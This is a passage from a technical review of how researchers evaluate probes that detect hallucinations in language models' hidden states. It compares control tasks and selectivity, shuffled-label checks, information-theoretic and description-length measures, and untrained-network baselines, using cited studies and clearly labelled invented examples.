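| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
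| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, compressed to 10 dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |

The 1,000-unit hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. A head that can memorize this much could easily gain 0.1 points by memorizing the usual tags of particular words, so the gain is no evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech nonlinearly. The linear head can also memorize a lot, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right.

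Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off random entries during training, did not improve the selectivity of the multilayer head. Stopping training early also had little effect on tagging. Reducing the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better, lowering the score by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 on the random ones. An L2 penalty or a smaller training set could also raise selectivity, but only at certain settings.

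The compressed linear head reduces the hidden state to ten numbers before computing the tag scores, so it matches the 10-unit multilayer head in number of weights and lacks only the ReLU. Adding the ReLU raised accuracy on the random tags from 64.0% to 80.6%. However, one sentence in the paper gives the small multilayer head 45 units instead of 10. At that size it would have about as many weights as the full linear head, which reached 71.2%. Depending on which size is correct, nonlinearity raised accuracy on the random tags by about 17 or 9 points with a similar number of weights, so parameter count alone doesn't measure how much a head can memorize.

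The two kinds of head also made different mistakes. The multilayer head was better at telling adjectives from nouns, but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, while the treebank labels it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the head had combined separate signs for names and plurals into a new feature.

In a harder task, the head had to find the word on which each other word depends grammatically. The control task randomly assigned each word type to attach to itself, the first word or the last word. The simpler head, a linear head's counterpart for pairs of words, scored 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6, while a multilayer head scored 92.3% with a selectivity of −0.7. A suitable L2 penalty raised the simpler head's score to 91.0%, so more than half of the multilayer head's apparent gain came from comparing it with an untuned baseline,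 as in several of the hallucination studies. A head with two hidden layers still reached 92.8% after tuning for selectivity, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about sentence structure is not available to the simpler head.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear tagger was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but it was also more accurate on the random tags (71.2% vs. 65.2%). The first layer's lead may therefore come from word identity being easier to decode there. Choosing a hallucination probe's layer by AUROC similarly risks favouring a layer where names are easy to recognize.

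*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) computes selectivity for linear and multilayer heads on newer language models, then subtracts the linear head's selectivity from the multilayer head's. It treats a negative difference as a sign that the extra capacity captures spurious correlations. For the ELMo taggers the difference is 4.5 − 26.0 = −21.5, but almost all of it arises because the multilayer head memorizes random tags better. This shows that the larger head had the capacity to exploit such correlations, not that it did so on the real task.

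### One random label per example

A simpler check, which resembles a control task, is to shuffle the labels of all the examples, train the head on some of them and test it on others. Each example then has its own random label, so nothing the head memorizes helps it on new examples.

Every head therefore scores at chance (0.5) on this check, however badly it overfits. For any two test examples with different random labels, the opposite assignment was just as likely, so the head ranks the pair correctly half the time, regardless of its size. If a researcher computes selectivity by subtracting this 0.5 from each head's real score, the most selective head is the one with the highest real score.

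Capacity does affect the training score in such an experiment, because a large head can perfectly fit the random labels it was trained on. Hewitt and Liang distinguish their own tasks, which assign a random label to each word type, from earlier work that measured the capacity of neural networks by assigning a random label to each example.

The random-label check in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* is almost certainly of the simpler kind, judging by its AUROC of 0.500. An appendix lists this score under the heading "Selectivity control" and credits Hewitt and Liang, but does not state how the labels were assigned or which head was used. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the study's 4,135 items average about five answers per question. If every question had kept one random label, most test items would have shared a question, and therefore a label, with training items, and a head that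 recognized questions would have scored well above 0.5.

Lee, Seo and Lim also list the result among five reasons to believe that the mean shift reflects hallucination rather than a superficial feature such as style. The result can't support that conclusion, because random labels are as unrelated to style as they are to truth, so a head that had learned only style would also fall to 0.5.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a similar check on 13 language models, using heads that sort retrieved evidence into three classes. Accuracy with shuffled labels averaged 0.332, close to the one-third expected by chance. It was 0.328 for both the smallest model (90 million parameters) and the largest (32 billion). A head on the largest model reads a much longer hidden state and can memorize far more, so a useful measure of capacity should have differed between the two models.

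In *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (2024), the probe heads performed worse when trained on random labels. This drop does not support the paper's conclusion that its probes "are not just memorising the training set", because a head that memorized random training labels would also fail on new items.

The confusion may partly come from how later work summarizes the method. In their survey, Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control-task baselines, but describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. They leave out the condition that a word must keep the same label in the test data. A researcher who followed their description literally could easily build the simpler check.

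Shuffling labels detects some kinds of leakage. If the same examples are in both the training and the test data, or if the researcher picks the best of many layers by test score, the AUROC on random labels rises above 0.5. The check can miss duplicates, because each copy gets its own random label. Shuffled labels would therefore have given an AUROC of 0.5 on Aiersilan's synthetic set even if repeated items had inflated the real scores.

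### A control task for hallucination

No published hallucination study appears to report selectivity separately for different kinds of head. Aiersilan and Singh both compared linear and multilayer heads by AUROC, and Lee, Seo and Lim reported a single figure, 0.500, without comparing heads. But Hewitt and Liang's method can be applied to hallucination detection with few changes, as long as something in the text can take the place of the word type.

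For a token-level detector, this can be the entity string, such as "1867" or "University of Vienna". For a detector that scores whole answers, it can be the question. The procedure for entities would be:

1. Have the language model write two answers to each prompt, and put one in the training data and the other in the test data, so that many entity strings occur in both.
2. Give each string a random label, "false" or "correct", with the same share of "false" as in the real data.
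3. Copy that label to every occurrence of the string, whatever the sentence says about it.
4. Train each head on these labels with the same layer, loss, L2 penalty and number of steps as on the real task.
5. Score the real and the control version of each head on the same test entities, and subtract.

The scores in the following example are invented. Four strings each occur twice in the test answers, once in a true statement and once in a false one. Coin tosses assigned the control label 1 to "1867" and "Paris" and 0 to "Vienna" and "1856". The last two columns show the scores from heads trained on the control labels.

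| Test sentence | Real label | Control label | Linear head | Multilayer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curie was born in 1867 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| *Nature* was founded in 1867 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Curie studied in Paris | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Freud was born in Paris | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Freud practised in Vienna | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Curie studied in Vienna | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
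| Freud was born in 1856 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Curie died in 1856 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Four items with control label 1 and four with control label 0 make 16 pairs. The linear head ranks 12 of them correctly, for a control AUROC of 0.75, and the multilayer head ranks 15 correctly, for 0.94. If the same designs, trained on the real labels, rank 14 and 15 of 16 pairs correctly, the linear head's selectivity is 2/16, or 0.125, and the multilayer head's is zero. The hidden layer adds one correctly ranked pair on the real task and three on the control task.

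Memorizing strings would not help with the real labels in this example, because every string is true in one sentence and false in another. It would often help in actual data, where a fabricated book title, for instance, is false wherever it appears. Question-level labels can be even easier to exploit. In the trivia data of Obeso and colleagues, all of a model's answers to one question have the same label, so if those answers appeared in both the training and test sets, a head could solve the real task perfectly by memorizing questions.

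#### Enough repetition and enough strings

The control measures memory only if the strings recur. Suppose that a share s of the test items, the same for both labels, have strings that also occurred in training. A head with perfect memory would put the familiar items with label 1 at the top of the ranking, the familiar ones with label 0 at the bottom and the unfamiliar ones in between, in random order. Chance then decides only the pairs in which both items are unfamiliar, so the highest possible AUROC is:

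1 − (1 − s)²/2

The limit is 0.875 if half of the test items have familiar strings, but 0.595 if only a tenth do, in which case even a head with unlimited memory would look highly selective. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each question in a benchmark a fixed random answer letter. This choice of unit follows Hewitt and Liang, but the control can reveal memorization only if the same questions appear in both the training and test data.

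*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows the effect of missing repetition. On several tasks that involve word sequences, the control head had to label word types it had not seen in training, and it did so badly that selectivity exceeded the real score. On two other tasks, about the grammatical links between words, selectivity was negative throughout the language model's training. The random labels depended only on the identity of the word, which was easier to read from the hidden states than sentence structure. Selectivity could well be negative for hallucination too, because the hidden state at the end of a name has to identify the name, while the signs of falsehood are weaker.

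The control task also needs enough different strings to reveal differences between the heads. If each string counts as roughly one point in Cover's count, every head would easily fit a control with 500 strings, so the control would show no difference between them. A control would need well over 8,000 recurring strings to exceed what a linear head on 4,096-entry hidden states can memorize, and the long training answers of Obeso and colleagues probably contain that many.

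Recurring strings are an unusual sample, however, because famous names recur much more often than page numbers or obscure titles and are probably more often correct. The real-task score used to calculate selectivity should come from these same items, but a separate score on unfamiliar strings better estimates how the detector will perform in use.

### Error rates that differ between groups

A head can also succeed by learning how common each label is, without memorizing particular items. Assigning each string a random label doesn't test for this, because it removes the differences in error rate between dates and citations, or between early and late parts of an answer. Testing for such a cue requires a control that preserves those differences.

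#### Six decoders that only knew the common colours

A control changed the conclusion of Nadaf's (2026) *Steerable but Not Decodable*. Nadaf studied function vectors, which are directions that make a language model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, when added to its hidden states. To test whether the correct answer could be read from the hidden states at all, Nadaf trained multilayer heads with 1,024 hidden units on 12 tasks and six models. A head counted as correct if the right answer was among its ten highest-scoring tokens.

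On the task of naming an object's typical colour, the heads scored between 0.824 and 0.882 on all six models. Nadaf then trained identical heads on a control version in which each object had a random colour. These scored between 0.882 and 0.985, at least as high as the original heads on every model. There are only about eight colour labels, so a head can ignore the object, list the common colours and be right most of the time.

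Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05 as well as a real score of at least 0.10, so all six colour results failed. The selectivity rule also changed the main finding, which concerns ten combinations of task and model where function vectors worked although the model's own output layer could not read the answer from the hidden states. The multilayer heads reached the required real score in nine of the ten, but only five also met the selectivity requirement and counted as finding the answer.

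Nadaf kept each object's random colour fixed across eight differently worded prompts, as Hewitt and Liang's method requires, but none of the test objects appeared in the training data. Memorized colours could not carry over, so the control revealed only guessing from label frequencies. Comparing the heads with a fixed list of common colours would have revealed this too. Nadaf infers that no decoder could recover object-specific colour information, but a measure that allows ten guesses among about eight colours could hardly have detected such information. The test set was also only a fifth of the 85 objects, or 17, and the score of 0.882 shared by four of the six real heads is 15 out of 17.

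This shortcut cannot inflate AUROC, because a head that gives every item the same score gets 0.5. It can inflate accuracy, as Liang and Wang's HealthBench results illustrated. But AUROC does rise if a head recognizes groups of items with different error rates.

#### Controls for position

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, designed two controls for this problem. They took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted each one into a second run, where the same model had to answer the same question without reasoning. They labeled a state 1 if the model then answered correctly. Linear heads learned to predict this label for unseen questions.

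States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a head could score well by estimating a state's position. The first control gives all states at one position the same random label, which keeps the overall success rate. Positions recur in every chain of reasoning, so they play the part of Hewitt and Liang's word types, and a head can solve this control only by recognizing position. The second control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, separately in each fold of the data. Every position then keeps its true success rate, but which question succeeds there is random. The AUROCs, averaged over 25 tasks, were:

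| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Real labels shuffled within positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The heads can recognize position to some extent, but on average the positions' true success rates raise AUROC only 0.03 to 0.05 above chance, so most of the real score must come from something else. Position mattered more for Llama on a set of multistep arithmetic problems, where the real AUROC was 0.879 and the shuffled control still reached 0.699. Position alone could account for about half of the margin over chance there. Selectivity against the shuffled control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but for Qwen on questions about causes, where the real AUROC was only 0.524, it was 0.042, a difference small enough that it could easily be chance.

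*Refit the Probe* (2026) builds a similar control differently, by swapping the labels of whole sequences so that each label keeps its position but belongs to the wrong sequence. On a task with nested brackets, control accuracy was between 0.2415 and 0.2432, almost exactly the 0.2423 expected from position alone, while heads trained on the real labels scored 1.000. The paper calls the difference selectivity, but this control, too, measures what a head can learn from position, not how much it can memorize.

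#### Entity types, topics and tasks

For hallucination, a researcher could likewise shuffle the real labels within each entity type, such as citations or dates, keeping the training and test data separate. In the earlier example of citations and dates, a head that recognizes only the type would keep its AUROC of 0.80 on these shuffled labels. If the same design scored 0.85 on the real labels, its selectivity would be only 0.05.

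The researcher should shuffle labels within groups that share the suspected cue. On RAGTruth, this would mean shuffling only among answers to the same kind of task, and for the ParaRel questions, only within subject areas. For long answers, grouping by position in the answer would also be worthwhile, in case errors become more common towards the end.

### Retraining the adapters on random labels

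For an adapter-trained head, the control has to train the adapters and the head together on the random labels. Each control run should start from the original language model, with a new linear head and adapters that have no effect yet. Everything else should match the real run, including the adapter rank, the extra weight on entity tokens, the gradual shift from token loss to entity loss and the KL penalty. A strong KL penalty restricts what the adapters can do, so leaving it out would overestimate how well they can memorize random labels. Mehrafarin and Konstas follow the same principle with their linear heads, training each control head with the L2 penalty they had chosen for the corresponding real head.

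A version of the control that needs less compute would freeze the adapters from the real run and train only a new linear head on the random labels. This would be a useful measure of how easily a linear head can recognize strings in the adapted hidden states, but it would leave out what the adapters themselves could have memorized. The adapters contain nearly all of the trainable parameters, so this version would miss most of the capacity to memorize.

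The full control is practical because training a detector takes little compute and random labels need no annotation. Repeating it with different random labels would also show how much the control score varies.

The adapter-trained head will probably have low selectivity. Random labels for 10,000 strings amount to at most 10,000 bits, and the adapters have about 39 million parameters to store them. If the adapters raise the control score by more than the 0.040 they added on long answers, the adapter-trained head is less selective than the linear one. For example, if the linear head scored 0.70 on the random labels and the adapter-trained head scored 0.90 (both invented figures), selectivity would fall from 0.854 − 0.70 = 0.154 to 0.894 − 0.90 = −0.006. This would show that the adapters can memorize entities, but not that memorization produced the gain on long answers, and researchers disagree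 about how much low selectivity should count against a head. A control score that hardly rose would be easier to interpret, because it would make memorized strings an unlikely explanation for the gain.

The same explanation can be tested more directly on the real detectors by dividing the test entities into those whose strings occurred in the training answers and those whose strings did not. If adapters help just as much on the unfamiliar strings, memorizing strings can't be the reason. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how language models count the letters in a word, tests only on words that did not occur in training. It argues that control tasks are inapplicable in this case because there is nothing to memorize.

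This is right about individual words, but the paper goes further and concludes that the split and a simple linear head together ensure that its results reflect what the hidden states represent. A new word can still have familiar features that predict the label, such as its length. Similarly, an unfamiliar citation is still recognizable as a citation, so a hallucination detector that passes the test on unfamiliar strings would still need the control that shuffles labels within entity types.

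## Objections to control tasks and other measures of what a probe adds

Low selectivity counts against a head only if reading a property from the hidden states differs from learning it from the labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) argues that there is no such difference. If this is right, control tasks are pointless and researchers should always use the most accurate head they can train.

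### The case for the most accurate probe

They wrote about grammar, but each step of their argument carries over to hallucination:

1. Probing a hidden state h means estimating how much information it contains about a label Y.
2. A probe's loss sets a lower limit on that amount, so the probe with the lowest loss gives the best estimate.
3. The language model computes h from the text, so h can't contain more information about Y than the text does.

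"Information" here is Shannon's mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about the label for someone who learns h:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h)

If false and correct items are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit. Nobody can compute H(Y | h) directly, because that requires knowing the true probability of each label for every possible hidden state. But a probe's expected loss on new data, in bits, is never below H(Y | h), and the excess is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Suppose a linear head has a loss of 0.6 bits and a multilayer head has a loss of 0.5. The linear head's loss implies that the hidden states contain at least 0.4 bits of information about the label, and the multilayer head's loss raises that lower bound to 0.5, which is a better estimate. On this view, the multilayer head's hidden layer adds no information about the label, which is why Pimentel and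 colleagues call the choice between reading and learning a false dichotomy.

The third step uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem that no computation on a text can increase its information about a label. If different texts always produce different hidden states, one could in principle reconstruct the text from h, so h and the text carry the same amount of information about the label. Pimentel and colleagues consider the assumption of distinct states mild, though they ignore rounding. With 16 bits per entry, a state with 4,096 entries has 65,536 bits, enough in principle to distinguish all sequences of up to about 3,900 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000.

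The language model also computes the adapted state h′ from the text, so in Shannon's sense h′ contains no more information than h. Anything the adapters bring in from earlier tokens was already in h, even if it was hard to extract. The rise in AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894 would then reflect only a better estimate of a fixed quantity, one that would be the same for every layer of every model, even an untrained one. Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence and conclude that we would learn about language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

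They also object to control tasks themselves. A lookup table with no trained parameters gets the random tag right for every word it has seen, so the task measures only memorization. Selectivity lowers a head's score for memorizing well, and they see no reason for this, since people also learn words by memorizing. This is a fair point for a deployed detector, since remembered strings can help on real text, but it is a poor defence of a head that researchers use to study the language model, because what the head memorized came from the labels.

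Their own experiments show the limits of the argument. They compared hidden states from BERT, an older language model, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT's states contain at least as much information about parts of speech as the word alone. Yet the estimates for BERT were lower than those for fastText in six of eleven languages, by as much as 0.13 bits in Turkish, although the researchers trained 50 networks for each estimate. They attribute this to limited training data. When data is limited, a probe's score therefore depends on how easily it can find the information as well as on how much there is.

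### Information that a given kind of head can use

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge the reply that a language model may make the information in a text easier to extract, even if it adds none. They knew of only one possible attempt to define ease of extraction, the concept of usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

Usable information equals Shannon's mutual information when the family of predictors includes every possible function, so Pimentel's argument covers that special case. For any smaller family, the third step of the argument fails because computation can create usable information.

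Researchers can choose the family of probe heads, but there is a good reason to consider linear ones. The language model's next layer starts by multiplying the (normalized) hidden state by weight matrices, so that first step could also extract anything a linear head can find.

All three designs, including adapters, can be treated as functions of the text. A linear head on frozen states is a special case of an adapter-trained head, with the adapters' output at zero. It is also a special case of a multilayer head, because ReLU(w·h) − ReLU(−w·h) equals w·h. A family of functions can't have a higher minimum loss than a smaller family it contains. With unlimited data and perfect training, hidden layers and adapters would therefore never do harm, and we should expect some gain from them. In practice, estimates also contain an error that grows with the complexity of the family, which could explain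 why Singh's multilayer head fell 0.194 behind the linear one on Hinglish prompts.

Usable information also suggests a better way to use a text-only baseline. Seo and colleagues subtracted the text classifier's AUROC from the probe's. If we measure in bits instead, and each reduces uncertainty about the label by 0.3 bits, subtraction gives zero even if the two catch different errors. *Conditional probing* trains one head on the baseline's features alone, with zeros in place of the hidden state, and another on the features and hidden state together. If the first head reduces uncertainty by 0.3 bits and the second by 0.5, the hidden state adds 0.2 bits. This estimate still depends on the quality of the baseline.

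### How many bits it takes to send the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction by how quickly a head learns. In its setup, a sender who has the hidden states and the labels transmits the labels to a receiver who has only the hidden states. If a head gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code can send that label in −log₂ p bits. This is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits for 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

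The receiver doesn't have the trained head, so the procedure, called online coding, builds it up on both sides:

1. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without a head, at 1 bit each for two classes.
2. Both sides train the same head on those labels, with the same settings and random seed.
3. The sender uses that head to encode the next block.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

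The total is the description length. In an invented example, half of 6,400 labels are "false" and half are "correct". After training on all of them, a linear head and a multilayer head each classify 88% of new items correctly, with a loss of 0.50 bits per label.

| Labels already sent | Labels in the next block | Linear head, bits per label | Linear head, bits | Multilayer head, bits per label | Multilayer head, bits |
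|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 80 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.70 | 140 | 0.95 | 190 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.60 | 240 | 0.85 | 340 |
| 800 | 800 | 0.55 | 440 | 0.75 | 600 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 0.50 | 800 | 0.60 | 960 |
| 3,200 | 3,200 | 0.50 | 1,600 | 0.55 | 1,760 |
| Total | 6,400 | | 3,400 | | 4,050 |

Encoding all 6,400 labels at the final loss would take 3,200 bits. The linear head takes 200 bits more than this and the multilayer head 850 more, because labels are encoded while the heads are still learning. These extra bits are the excess description length introduced earlier. They favour the linear head, although the two heads are equally accurate. Code length might therefore help choose between heads with tied accuracy, such as those in the study by Aiersilan, although the study's small training sets would make the result noisy.

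#### Code lengths for real and random tags

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with multilayer heads. On ELMo's word vectors, before the model adds any context, a head with two hidden layers was more accurate on random tags than on real ones (96.3% vs. 93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. This can happen because a word's vector determines its random tag exactly, while its real tag can depend on context. But sending the random tags took 302 kilobits, compared with 173 for the real ones. The head has to learn each word's random tag separately, whereas similar words tend to share real tags.

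Voita and Titov tried ten head designs. The real tags had the shorter code in all ten, while accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight. They conclude that description length doesn't require a search for the right settings. That holds for which code is shorter, but the size of the difference depends on the head. On the word vectors, the code for the real tags varied only from 163 to 173 kilobits, but the code for the random tags varied from 275 to 438 and was longest for the narrowest heads.

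The experiments varied the depth of the head but did not include a linear one. On ELMo's first layer, a head with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.7% accuracy and needed 88 kilobits. Adding a second such layer gave 97.5% and 96 kilobits, so the extra capacity made the labels harder to learn without improving accuracy.

Description length has two weaknesses as a measure for hallucination probes. First, it penalizes overconfidence severely, since a label to which the head gave a probability of 0.01 adds 6.6 bits to the code. A linear head with 4,096 weights can fit the first few thousand labels perfectly and become far too confident, so a researcher who doesn't retune the L2 penalty for each block will mostly measure bad tuning. Second, an easy cue also produces a short code, a weakness that excess description length shares.

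#### Description length for adapters

Online coding suits adapters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that the sender and receiver start from the same initial model and that the sender never transmits any parameters. So neither the eight billion pretrained parameters nor the 39 million in the adapters add to the code length in themselves. The adapters lengthen the code only if they predict badly until they have seen enough labels.

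For each block, the researcher would rerun the whole training schedule from the original language model, as for the control task. All the heads would need the same blocks, with each answer kept whole so that neighbouring tokens stay together. The code should use one label per entity and the ordinary log loss, because the detector's own loss gives some tokens ten times the weight of others. If each block doubles the data, the extra runs use about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on of the training set, which adds up to roughly one more full run.

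Adapters might have a shorter code than the linear head but require more learning, so a study should report both code length and the amount of learning. If the adapters led from the first few hundred answers, that would suggest elicitation or an easy cue, while a lead that appeared only after 10,000 answers would point towards teaching. Donoway and colleagues warn that description length by itself doesn't cleanly separate elicitation from teaching. Their result that the excess averages zero is for random labels drawn anew for every example. In a control task the labels recur, so memorizing them shortens the code and the excess is positive.

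### When the pretrained model helps with random labels

Control tasks assume that only the probe can learn random labels, because the language model has no information about them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found evidence against this. Their probe has no separate head. They gave GPT-2, a small language model, a sentence followed by the word to classify, and took the model's next token as the answer, with one new token for each part of speech. They trained only a prefix, a set of vectors that every layer can attend to as if they belonged to 200 extra tokens at the start of the text.

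They compared the prefix with a linear and a multilayer head on GPT-2's frozen states, then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives accuracies in percent. Always guessing the most common tag would score 12.58% on the real tags and 6.58% on the random ones.

| Probe | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Untrained GPT-2, real tags | Untrained GPT-2, random tags |
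|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer head | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear head | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prefix is the worst probe by selectivity, with 19.80 points compared with 40.81 for the linear head. But it fails on the untrained model, which suggests that it is the least able of the probes to learn the task by itself. Li and colleagues trust the result on the untrained model and conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on the representations as well as on the probe.

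However, the prefix has about 3.7 million trainable parameters (12 layers, two vectors per position in each layer, 768 entries per vector), roughly a hundred times as many as the linear head. Taken alone, the 74.48% could therefore reflect the prefix's capacity. The stronger evidence is that a prefix of the same size achieved only 7.66% on the untrained model. But training may have failed there, because the prefix has to act through twelve layers of random weights and each probe was trained on only one pass through the data.

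Without pretraining, scores on random tags fell by 67 points for the prefix, 24 for the multilayer head and 13 for the linear head. A head on frozen states benefits from pretraining only because words are easier to recognize in a trained model's hidden states. A prefix can also use the model's attention and feed-forward layers for part of the computation.

Adapters can do the same, and Li and colleagues cite research that treats prefixes as a kind of adapter. Suppose a control task labels every mention of "University of Vienna" as false. A pretrained model can already combine those three words into one recognizable name, so the adapters need only attach the label. A high control score would then measure how well the adapters and the pretrained model learn together, and would be little evidence of the adapters' own capacity. Subtracting it from the real score would penalize adapters for using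 the pretrained model well, even though the real task may depend on that. Low selectivity is therefore weaker evidence against an adapter-trained head than against a multilayer head on frozen states. Comparing the gain on familiar and unfamiliar strings avoids this problem because it uses only the real labels.

### Untrained and weaker networks

A control task changes only the labels. Another approach keeps the real labels and replaces the language model with one that can't have learned the property. Any performance the probe still achieves must come from its own training, the structure of the network, or cues in the text and labels, which random control labels remove.

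Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, used an untrained network as a baseline for grammar probes. With all the labelled data, a multilayer head on the untrained network's states was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained model on parts of speech and 8 points behind on a finer set of grammatical categories. With 1% of the data, it did worse than every trained model and worse than a rule that gives each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the head was recognizing neighbouring words and memorizing their tags. When they tested this, neighbouring words were easier to identify from the untrained network's states than from any trained model's.

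A probe that beats chance on a trained model may not do detectably better than the same kind of probe on a model with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear heads to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using BERT's hidden states, then repeated this on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights. Heads on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the untrained copies. When the task was identifying parts of speech, only the middle layers gave results distinguishable from those on the untrained copies.

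The result is very different for true and false statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B random weights and trained four simple probes on statements about animals. AUROC on held-out statements was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for all four on the pretrained model. The paper concludes that pretraining produces the direction for truth and that the probes can't construct it by themselves. The experiment shows that the signal depends on pretraining, at least for one simple dataset. But random weights also destroy the similarities between words, so a probe can no longer apply what it learned about one obscure name to another, and topic and rarity would stop being useful cues along with truth.

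A less drastic baseline keeps the trained word vectors and randomizes only the layers above them. When Voita and Titov did this with ELMo, encoding the real part-of-speech tags took 462 kilobits from the word vectors alone, 294 from the randomized first layer and 192 from the trained one. The randomized layer shortened the code because it mixes in context, and training shortened it by another 102 kilobits.

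For hallucination detection, a weaker trained model would be an even more useful baseline than a network with random weights. A small language model, or an early checkpoint of the same one, can encode topic, style and entity type but far fewer facts. If a head trained on its hidden states did almost as well as one trained on the full model's, most of the score would not depend on the full model's extra factual knowledge. This baseline is also fairer to adapters, which may be unable to learn anything on random weights. Researchers could train linear heads and heads with adapters on both models, then check whether adapters improve the score more on the full model. The comparison would give only a rough estimate of how much the score depends on factual knowledge, because the weaker model also encodes some facts.

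### The measures compared

| Measure | Question it answers | Cost | Heads it can compare fairly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity on a control task | How much better does the head do on real labels than on random labels it can memorize? | One extra training run per head, and text in which many strings recur | Linear and multilayer heads on the same frozen states. It is harder on adapters, because the pretrained model helps them learn random labels. |
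| Loss of the best available probe | At least how much information about the label do the hidden states contain? | A broad search over designs and settings | None, since it only selects the most accurate head |
| Usable information | How much does the input reduce the loss for this family of heads? | One well-tuned run per head, with enough data to limit overfitting | Linear and multilayer heads, and adapters if the text counts as the input |
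| Conditional probing | What do the hidden states add to a baseline such as text features? | Two runs per head, and a good baseline | All three, if each head gets the same baseline features |
| Description length | How many bits do the labels take, including the cost of learning? | About one extra full run per head, with retuning at each block | All three, if they start from the same language model and get the same blocks |
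| Untrained network | How much of the score depends on pretraining? | One run per set of random weights, and about 100 sets for a test at the 1% level | Linear and multilayer heads. Adapters may fail to train at all. |
| Weaker trained network | How much of the score depends on what the stronger model has learned beyond the weaker one? | One run per head on the second model | All three, if the hidden states are of similar size or the heads are well regularized |
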